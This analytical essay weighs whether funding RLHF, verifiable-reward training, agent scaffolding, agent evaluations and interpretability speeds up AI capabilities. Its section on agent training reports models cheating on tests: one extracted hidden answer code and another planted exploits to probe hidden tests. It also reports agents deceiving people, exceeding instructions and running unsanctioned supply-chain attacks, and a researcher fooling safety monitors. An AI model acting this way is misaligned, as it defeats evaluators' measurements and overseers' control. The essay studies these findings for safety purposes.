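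The strongest evidence against Christiano is in the InstructGPT paper. Contractors preferred the RLHF model to the imitation model 73 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well". But the imitation model in that test had learned only from answers written by people. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 on the best model-written answers, which gave it some of the benefit of feedback without reinforcement learning. In a similar method called rejection sampling, a reward model picks the answers to train on. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* describes this method as a natural step before full RLHF.

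The answer therefore depends on which research a funder could have refused to support. Refusing to fund only the reinforcement learning step would have left developers with something like text-davinci-002. Refusing to fund any research on learning from human ratings might have set them back further, but rating a model's answers and keeping the best ones is simple enough that someone would probably have tried it soon.

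In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened and insulted users. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and took it as an example of what a company could build with the next best method after RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft had used such a method came from a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that two models trained without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not. Habryka offered to bet that more imitation training alone would leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

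One participant suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones. This would explain why the two 2022 models looked similar on ordinary tasks. It would also matter commercially, since a large company's decision to release a chatbot depends partly on the chatbot's worst behaviour. Tests on restaurant reviews don't show what happens when thousands of people try to provoke a model. The Sydney case is consistent with this explanation, but also with Christiano's.

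Another participant mentioned Character.AI, whose chatbots impressed many users and seemed to rely on prompts and on training with role-play dialogue. A popular chatbot trained without RLHF would have supported Christiano's position. But the participants didn't know how the company had trained its underlying models, so the example supports neither side.

Overall, the evidence favours Christiano's view of how RLHF affected what models could do, though Habryka still has a reasonable case about its effect on what companies could sell. The evidence doesn't support crediting RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, because ChatGPT also had a better base model and a free chat page.

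### Whether the safety benefit arrived

In Christiano's view, the most compelling argument against the impact of his work is that most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well with models like GPT-3 and began to work only with later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could instead have spent those years on approaches that suited small models and waited for others to develop RLHF.

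This makes the early start less valuable, though not more harmful. It also weakens the general claim that basic solutions must come first. Researchers may need those solutions before they can study harder problems, but having them several years early helps little if models are too weak for the next step.

Other critics thought RLHF made models more dangerous. They argued that a pretrained model only predicts text, while RLHF teaches it to aim at a result. Christiano accepted a simple version of this argument, that a model that imitates people won't deliberately do things its demonstrators wouldn't do, while a model that seeks a high score may find creative and harmful ways to get one. He saw no good evidence for the broader claims. Critics cited an Anthropic study in which RLHF models said they didn't want to be shut down, but a participant in the debate pointed out that large models without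 RLHF had given much the same answers.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Since 2024, developers have gained a great deal from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a person, checks each answer. The program compares the solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs code against a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers can run this training for much longer than people could keep rating answers.

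*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT onwards. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model released in November 2024, coined the name RLVR and used the method as the last of three training stages, after imitation and training on comparisons between answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose results came mainly from large-scale RLVR. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and then combining them into one model, as DeepSeek did with more than ten specialists for V4.

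RLVR reuses some of the engineering behind RLHF. Both fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Irving's team at OpenAI had to build a lot of software to do this at scale. Companies that had used RLHF already had such software and people who knew how to run it.

But RLVR replaces the human judgement at the centre of RLHF with automatic scores. Reinforcement learning had already done well at Atari games using such scores, and RLVR applies them to mathematics and code.

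OpenAI's reasoning models also draw on work outside RLHF. In *Jakub and Szymon*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with scaling up reinforcement learning when most people thought it wouldn't scale, which led to a program that played the video game Dota. He says that they and two colleagues also drove the first ideas behind the reasoning breakthrough. These researchers would have known about reinforcement learning even if RLHF had never been developed.

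In the clearest test, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a precursor to R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no imitation stage. Lambert and Timbers describe R1-Zero as a way to produce the first examples of reasoning for the full R1. Its training showed that a strong enough pretrained model can learn to reason without demonstrations or ratings from people. By late 2024, though, the internet text used for pretraining may have included many answers from chatbots trained with RLHF.

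This supports Christiano's view that RLHF was replaceable, but it makes another of his claims look less reassuring. In 2023 he wrote that RLHF didn't seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk and worked only indirectly, by making AI more useful. That may still be true of RLHF itself, but reinforcement learning on language models has since improved coding and reasoning directly. A funder in 2017 who considered only the effects of human feedback would have missed what the same software could do with a different reward.

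Habryka can also argue that ChatGPT's success helped pay for the computers on which companies later ran RLVR. That would be a real contribution, but it depends on the same disputed question of how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, so it shouldn't count as a second externality.

To blame RLHF for reasoning models, someone would have to show that companies built them sooner because of it, and nobody appears to have estimated how much sooner. Nearly three years passed between the InstructGPT paper and R1, which suggests that a lack of experience with RLHF wasn't the main obstacle. Companies more likely needed stronger pretrained models, which would also explain why Christiano's follow-up research had to wait. RLHF could plausibly have sped up the development of reasoning models by weeks or a few months, but not by several years, because the researchers who scaled up reinforcement learning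 for games were already at OpenAI.

### Feedback research that may still deserve money

Christiano wanted each RLHF project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, and he never claimed that all RLHF research is good for safety. In 2023 he listed the kinds of work he found most promising.

Training on ordinary human ratings could teach a model to be convincing instead of correct when people can't easily judge its answers and nothing else reveals whether they are right. For example, the model might assess the long-term effects of a policy or find a flaw in a proof that few people can follow. Researchers could give raters better tools, including AI assistants, or study whether a model that learns to be accurate on checkable questions stays accurate on the others.

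Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has made research on human feedback more important but also riskier to fund. Companies can already train models on questions with known answers, so the unsolved safety problem lies mostly in questions without them. But a reliable reward for legal advice, business strategy or scientific judgement would let companies improve models in those fields as they did in mathematics. A method that makes the reward accurate will probably also make the model more capable.

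Some projects in the same area do less to advance capabilities. A researcher can measure how often persuasive wrong answers fool expert judges without producing a better reward signal. Another item on Christiano's list is to look for cases where a model knows something but doesn't report it. This could still help developers draw out hidden knowledge, as Hendrycks noted about lie detectors, but it doesn't teach the model anything new.

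Christiano also favoured work on failures that are too rare or too dangerous to show up in training data. A chatbot company can tolerate one bad answer in 10,000 and fix the problem later, but a single failure in a system that controls something dangerous may be impossible to undo. Safety researchers therefore need methods that achieve much lower failure rates. Companies have less reason to fund these methods while their customers are satisfied, though agents that act on their own may change that.

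His most contested suggestion was to create small examples of the failures people fear. Researchers could train a weak model against an even weaker overseer and see whether the model behaves well until it can get around the overseer, then seizes the reward. He thought this would persuade many machine-learning researchers that stronger models might do the same to stronger overseers, and would give them something concrete to fix.

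One critic compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Another argued that a small example teaches something about future systems only if its abilities arise in the same way as theirs, so the search for a realistic example is partly a search for new capabilities. Christiano replied that researchers can create the motive to misbehave through the experiment's set-up, without making the model more capable, and that a weak model that beats a weak overseer endangers no one outside the laboratory. But he accepted that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work and that outside oversight is reasonable.

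His reply is convincing for experiments that use an existing model and an artificially weak overseer, but less so when the failure appears only in a more capable agent, because the researchers have to build that agent first.

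## Agent scaffolding and tests of agent ability

Improving the scaffolding is often the cheapest way for researchers to get a more capable agent for an experiment, because a small team can do it without paying for a training run.

Scaffolding, which many researchers call a "harness", includes the basic prompts, tools, memory and loop. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that it can also supply written guidance for particular kinds of task, call other models for help, or run several attempts and take a vote.

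### One task through a simple loop

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. For example, a charity could give such an agent a folder of accounts and ask how much more it spent on rent in 2025 than in 2024.

1. The scaffold sends the model the question, some instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a command to list the files. It can only produce text, so the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to what the model will read next.
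3. The model sees two spreadsheets and writes a short program to add up the rent. The scaffold runs the program, which fails because the 2024 spreadsheet uses the heading "premises" instead of "rent".
4. The model reads the error message and corrects the program. This time the program returns £18,000 for 2024 and £21,500 for 2025.
5. The model submits £3,500 as its answer, and the scaffold ends the loop.

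In a longer task, the record of actions and results eventually exceeds what the model can read at once, so the scaffold has to delete or summarise part of it. If it deletes the error message from step 3, the model may repeat the mistake.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, also uses a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe (METR, 2026). Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. Like the step-checking agent that the university group wanted to build, Triframe could both stop a harmful action and finish more tasks.

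### How much scaffolding adds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two scaffolds for the same model. With the standard scaffold, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The other scaffold uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score with it was 99.9 per cent.

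Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the same setting, the gap between the scaffolds is 36 to 80 points.

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the gap can be so large. OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model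 produced about a sixth as much text.

However, these gains are weak evidence of what a grant for better scaffolding could achieve. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and already used them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The official scaffold left out these features, which the model relied on, so restoring them gave OpenAI's customers nothing new.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA's questions require several steps of reasoning and tools such as web search and file reading. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of questions. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may account for part of the difference.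 Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on scaffolding, but on the harder questions Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained more from structured scaffolds than the weaker Anthropic models did.

Gaps between well-designed scaffolds can be much smaller. METR tested whether Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, beat its own general-purpose scaffolds, and found no clear difference. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold 50.7 per cent of the time, and Codex beat its Triframe scaffold 14.5 per cent of the time. The test may understate how well the two products perform, because they are designed for users who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone.

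In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold affected how much text the agent used much more than whether it could do the work. For a given model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, but one scaffold could use up to 40 times as much text as another for each task it solved.

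UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that scaffolding may once have mattered more. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, by almost 40 per cent over a simple ReAct agent. Until then, each new model in a simple loop had scored below the best agent built on its predecessor. The gap has since narrowed. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolding had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold developers hadn't yet caught up with the newest models.

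A funder estimating the capabilities externality of a new scaffold should compare it with the best agent already available. Comparing it with a bare loop, or with a loop that discards the model's earlier reasoning, will make almost any new scaffold look like a large advance.

### The case for leaving agent building unfunded

A new agent scaffold can work with existing models and costs nothing to copy, so anyone who can pay for access to a strong model could be using it within days of a grantee publishing it. A new training method helps only developers who can afford to train a model with it. Scaffolds also cost little to make, so a modest grant could plausibly produce an improved one. This makes agent building a more natural target for restraint than, say, research on chips.

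Gundlach and colleagues found that, in some cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for a particular benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving would be equal to roughly two years of progress. They caution that such scaffolds may suit only the benchmark they were made for. They also cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that some improvements made after training, including scaffolding, raise performance as much as multiplying the computing power for pretraining by 10 to 100.

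A published scaffold won't help every developer who can use it. On GAIA, switching from one scaffold to another made some models more accurate and others less. Developers may also train a model to work inside a particular scaffold, which makes that scaffold less useful to competitors. Gundlach and colleagues think this could limit the damage from a leak like the one in March that exposed Claude Code's scaffolding. But they warn that if a scaffold works well with any model, a single leak could improve many models with little adaptation.

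Companies that sell agents also have strong reasons to improve them without foundation money, so a grant for this work may be more wasteful than dangerous. The danger is greater when a company would have kept a design secret, because a grantee who publishes the same design gives it to every competitor, including those furthest behind.

One participant in an online debate about METR's tests thought even the best scaffolds were useful only briefly. METR had put a lot of effort into improving its agents' scores on its own tasks, but he thought it gained little compared with waiting six months for companies to train better models. If that is typical, funding a scaffold brings a given level of ability forward by months at most, until the next model makes the scaffold unnecessary. The externality would be brief, unless companies used the better agents in the meantime to speed up their own research.

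### Christiano's case that scaffolded agents are safer

In 2023, when agents were still weak, Christiano argued that they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He meant agents made of language models that solve small tasks people can understand and pass results to one another in ordinary language.

Such an agent pursues a goal by choosing steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. Even the models of 2023 would avoid steps that people found unacceptable. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score, so there is no score for the agent to raise without doing the intended task, a failure called reward hacking. For example, a bookkeeping agent rewarded for balanced accounts might invent a payment to balance them, but an agent that only proposes steps a good bookkeeper would take has less reason to do so.

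Christiano also argued that good scaffolding lets weaker models reach a given level of ability. He worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it expects this to serve some other aim later. He thought deceptive alignment became less likely as the individual models became simpler and relied more on connections that people had designed. An overseer could also read what passed between the parts and intervene at many points.

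This argument compared two routes to the same level of ability, but a funder can't hold that level fixed. Once someone publishes a better scaffold, companies will use it with their strongest models as well as their weak ones. Christiano accepted that better agents would attract investment and leave less time to prepare. He tentatively guessed that the net effect was still good, partly because he saw an overhang in agents. Even so, he advised researchers against building agents as a way to improve safety.

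Habryka disagreed. He expected developers to train agents end to end, letting a model attempt whole tasks in a complicated environment and rewarding it for the results. The planning would then move inside the model, and people would learn less and less from the steps they could read. He considered this among the worst ways AI could develop. He also doubted that splitting up tasks worked. Auto-GPT, a popular program of the time that broke a goal into sub-tasks, was mostly a failure, and Habryka knew of no fair test in which this approach had beaten a well-written prompt.

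Another participant offered Voyager as an example. This agent played Minecraft fairly well, and its developers had shown that the separate parts of its scaffold mattered. Habryka agreed this was a good example but still thought a company like OpenAI would solve the same problem mainly with reinforcement learning and add only a little scaffolding at the end.

Christiano expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, probably less than RLHF had. He was willing to bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, compared with answering immediately. He still wanted to train models further, because he thought scaffolding alone would probably not be competitive. But he wanted the reward for each step to depend on an overseer's opinion of it, not on the results of carrying it out. One commenter warned that an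 agent could learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes, especially if the overseer was itself a language model.

### How agents are trained now, and whether they cheat

Habryka was closer to the truth about training. Reinforcement learning that rewards results is behind the recent gains in coding and reasoning. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason privately before using a tool and to carry that reasoning through long conversations, as they do in its products. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code in a similar way. They don't know how much Claude gains from this, though Claude models did exceptionally well in that scaffold.

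Christiano's bet on written reasoning has held up better. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI still relied on reasoning in ordinary language on hard tasks. None could carry out a long chain of dependent steps without writing it down, so end-to-end training had not yet hidden their planning.

The same investigation suggests that reading a model's notes helps monitors catch misbehavior. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately. But only some people can read a model's notes. ARC Prize could not see the private reasoning that its second scaffold carried forward for Astra, whereas OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6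 Sol.

Christiano's most testable claim was that agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

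The cheating was common enough to make Sol's ability hard to measure. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

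METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The middle figure has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks.

By then agents had become useful. METR found that they could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent. So Christiano's expectation came true for part of programming at most, and for work in general, serious cheating came before usefulness. One would expect this if developers train on results, because tasks with easily checked results are the easiest both to train on and to game.

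METR thinks that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording also affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate doesn't depend on the model alone. Gaming a test also does no direct harm. But METR's wider investigation found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. During 2026, AI companies and government testers also disclosed several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised.

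This evidence counts against Christiano's forecast that the field would move toward his preferred kind of agent, which is built from weak models and rewarded only for steps that an overseer approves. It doesn't show that such an agent would have cheated, because Sol, though it ran in a simple scaffold, was a very strong model. The kind of agent Christiano described could still be safer at the same level of ability. For a grant decision the forecast matters more, since a new scaffold would benefit the agents that companies actually build.

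Companies may be able to reduce the cheating. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to exceed its authority. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But UK AISI reported the same month that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other systems depend on. METR had warned in June that a model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's own test can't rule that out, and AISI's result suggests that the improvement depends on the situation.

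### Publishing what agents can do

A funder can refuse to pay for better agents and still pay for tests of existing ones, as Open Philanthropy did. But the two are hard to separate entirely, because a tester needs a good scaffold to avoid underestimating what a company or a criminal could do with the same model. Building that scaffold produces a better agent, and publishing the details would help others build one too.

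This problem seems less serious than it did in 2023. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggests that simple scaffolds now give a reasonably accurate measure of a model's ability in software work, so testers may not have to invent anything. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a simple scaffold can still give badly wrong results if it removes a feature the model needs, but in that case the tester can switch on a feature that the developer already sells.

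Christiano thought publishing test results reduced risk even if it brought some extra investment. A company that underestimates its model may not protect it well enough against theft, or may wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to what AI can demonstrably do, and reckless policies are harder to defend when the evidence is public. He believed a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent.

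He expected the harm to be smaller because the people who push AI forward use the models every day and so have the least to learn from published tests. An official who has only read about the models learns much more. Developers were also already investing so heavily that shortages of chips and trained staff would limit the effect of any further enthusiasm. And recent progress had come mostly from larger and more efficient models, which didn't depend on detailed knowledge of what agents could do.

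Putting these together, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration. If he overestimated the ratio by a factor of four, the benefits would still exceed the harm. But the guess depends on governments and companies acting on what they learn. Christiano was also not a neutral judge, since he had encouraged the creation of ARC Evals, which later became METR, and wrote the argument at its request.

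Part of Christiano's case doesn't depend on better agents being safe. One commenter was much less sure of their safety than he was, but agreed that understanding what AI can do was valuable, and thought this was enough to justify publishing a good deal.

Others objected that tests help developers more than scaffolds do. A hard benchmark gives developers a target, and once a model succeeds on it, everyone learns that the task is possible. One commenter cited Sakana AI's automated scientist, and thought the news that language models could do a whole research project, if only passably, had mattered more than Sakana's scaffold. Another worried that companies would compete for the top score on tests of dangerous abilities. He suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models, without naming the model. This would show policymakers what AI could do and keep companies from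 advertising a win, but it would also hide which company needed policymakers' attention.

### What ARC Evals withheld in 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the report that prompted Christiano's defence, tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. ARC Evals set 12 tasks, ranging from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. Its simple agents completed only the easiest tasks.

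ARC Evals did not publish the agents' complete transcripts or its more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. It offered to consider access requests from safety evaluation researchers and planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk and done little to advance dangerous capabilities. But it chose to be cautious because some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns and there had been little public debate.

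The concern had some basis. The programmer behind Auto-GPT told ARC Evals that a description of its tests in OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's risks had inspired him. ARC Evals thought that someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, since LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had appeared earlier and independently.

A short description reached Auto-GPT's developer, and withholding transcripts would not have stopped that. Withholding them also did not stop outsiders from building comparable agents. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how someone outside the group wrote a new agent and reproduced results from the report. ARC Evals' caution therefore probably delayed other developers very little, at least while agents were weak and easy to build. It also left other people with less evidence for judging how the agents failed.

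### How openly testers publish now

METR is now considerably more open about its measurements. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for named models and links to the raw data and analysis code. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, which at least one government unit uses.

UK AISI also names models when it publishes results. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* disclosed an internal estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking and other cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in the previous November's estimate. It added that two newer models substantially exceeded both trends. AISI offers an open-source version of its framework for testing agents on such tasks. Its general testing software, Inspect, has a companion package that includes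 a working ReAct agent, and Starace, an independent researcher, used both to compare scaffolds.

The basic agent and the scores are public, but AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. ARC Evals drew the line in a different place in 2023. AISI's approach seems sensible as long as the public agents are no better than what developers already have. One commenter on Christiano's argument gave similar advice about new work, recommending that researchers release the test so companies and safety researchers can check their own agents, but withhold any agent that beats the best available.

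Commercial secrecy now limits openness at least as much as worries about acceleration do. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A foundation that pays for independent tests can free testers from depending on the developer for money, but they will still need the developer to give them access to unreleased models.

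## Interpretability

Developers can use a better agent scaffold as soon as someone publishes it. An interpretability finding is less immediately useful, because an engineer still has to use the explanation to build a better model. The case for restraint in interpretability depends on how often engineers succeed in doing so.

### How understanding a network could improve it

Developers train neural networks without knowing how the finished networks work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which parts of a network do what. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this knowledge could improve AI.

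If researchers know which mechanism lets one kind of network do a task, engineers can check whether a competing design lacks it. Knowing when a mechanism forms could also help engineers debug training. A model's error sometimes drops suddenly when it gains a new ability, so if the drop never happens, something may have gone wrong.

Developers could also choose better training data by using influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a given answer. A developer who wants better answers about chemistry could find the examples that helped most and collect more like them. Developers could also speed up a finished model by skipping calculations that don't change its answers. They could also use a signal from inside the model as a reward in training, for example by penalising the model whenever its internal state suggests it is making something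 up.

Most of the capability gains expected from interpretability have not happened yet. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that people generally train, test and debug modern AI systems with methods that don't depend on understanding the systems' internals. They also found few interpretability tools that make leading systems safer in practice, so the safety benefits are about as hard to find as the capability gains.

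### Induction heads

The best-documented capabilities externality in interpretability began with Anthropic's research on transformers, the network design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads pick out relevant earlier tokens and copy information from them.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. For example, if a letter mentions Priya Raman and "Priya" appears again a page later, the head helps the model predict "Raman" as the next word. The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

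1. In an earlier layer, one head gives each token information about the token before it. "Raman" now carries the information that it followed "Priya".
2. In a later layer, when the model reaches the second "Priya", the induction head searches for a token that followed "Priya" before. It finds "Raman" and makes that word more likely to come next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model isn't just recalling common phrases from its training data. Models with only one layer of attention don't develop induction heads.

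*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. The researchers measured this ability by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared in a short period early on, while the induction heads were forming. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too.

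Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, so something else that develops at the same time might explain the learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from three fairly small language models learning to predict artificial sequences. With all their induction heads disabled, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

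Olsson and colleagues did this work for safety reasons. They hoped that closely studying one sudden change during training would help people understand others, since dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly.

### How H3 used the finding

Attention is expensive for long texts because the model compares every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state-space model avoids this by reading one token at a time and keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state:

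new state = *A* × old state + *B* × input

output = *C* × new state + *D* × input

A state-space model learns the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* in training. The computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 such models were clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) examines whether they lacked some ability or had simply been tuned less and run on less suitable hardware.

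Small models were given two tests. In the induction test, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must name the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2".

| Two-layer model | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
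| S4D, a state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both. One of its memories shifts its contents by one place at each step, so when the model reads "2" right after "a", this memory still holds the "a". Multiplying the two signals stores the "2" in a second memory, which keeps it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "2".

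The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity, a common measure of prediction error, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | – |

H3 closed most of the gap, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by a point. But Gated State Spaces, which had done little better than guessing on the induction test, did almost as well as the H3 hybrid when given two attention layers. The insight from interpretability therefore improved a pure state-space model by three points, but improved the hybrid, the version that beat the transformer, by only 0.2.

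Fu and colleagues trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size trained on the same collection. It averaged 56.8 per cent on a set of language tasks without examples in the prompt, while GPT-Neo averaged 54.6 and OPT, another transformer, averaged 55.5. With long prompts, a smaller hybrid produced 1,240 tokens a second, compared with 520 for a transformer of similar size. To train at this scale, the team also needed a faster way to run state-space models on AI chips, which was unrelated to induction heads.

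Interpretability research was only partly responsible for H3. Associative recall came from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, and the multiplication came from an existing method called linear attention. Olsson and colleagues mainly contributed a reason to take the two tests seriously, by arguing that this kind of skill explains most in-context learning. Someone might have tried the same tests without that argument, but Fu and colleagues used it to explain their choice.

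### The 2023 case study and its forecast

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 essay, discussed H3 and its follow-up, Hyena, for which Poli and colleagues also credited interpretability. It concluded that these two papers would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, because this type of design seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. It also concluded that capabilities externalities are a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, and suggested learning from the military how to share results within a restricted group. But it said that interpretability is probably crucial for alignment and that secrecy has very serious drawbacks, and it left open whether publishing was worth the risk.

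The forecast needs some revision. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, October 2025), a paper from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, reported that a hybrid had beaten full attention in fair comparisons for the first time, on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. Most of the hybrid's layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that, like a state-space model, keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token.

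Moonshot AI ran these tests itself, but it then built its largest model this way. That model, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's *Kimi K3* (2026), about a thousand times as many as the largest H3 model. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and the company kept all 69 in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) described K3 as the leading open model. The forecast was therefore wrong about open models, if a hybrid counts as the same type of design. It may still be right about the leading closed models, because few outsiders know what designs they use.

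One part of K3, the short convolution, can be traced back to H3. hfviewer (2026) lists short convolutions among the components of Kimi Delta Attention. They mix each token with the few tokens just before it, much as the earlier head does in the induction mechanism. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, on the website of Tri Dao, who co-led the H3 work, calls this component central to most of the best linear models. It names H3 as one of the first two recurrent designs to use a version of it, and credits Anthropic's work on induction heads as the inspiration.

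RWKV-4, the other early design, used a similar mechanism called token shift. If its developers found it without reading about induction heads, the idea was probably easy to replace. The developers of Mamba-3 have also found ways to do the same job without a separate short convolution. H3 failed in later experiments on associative recall, while Mamba, a successor that popularised the short convolution in its current form, did almost as well as the transformers.

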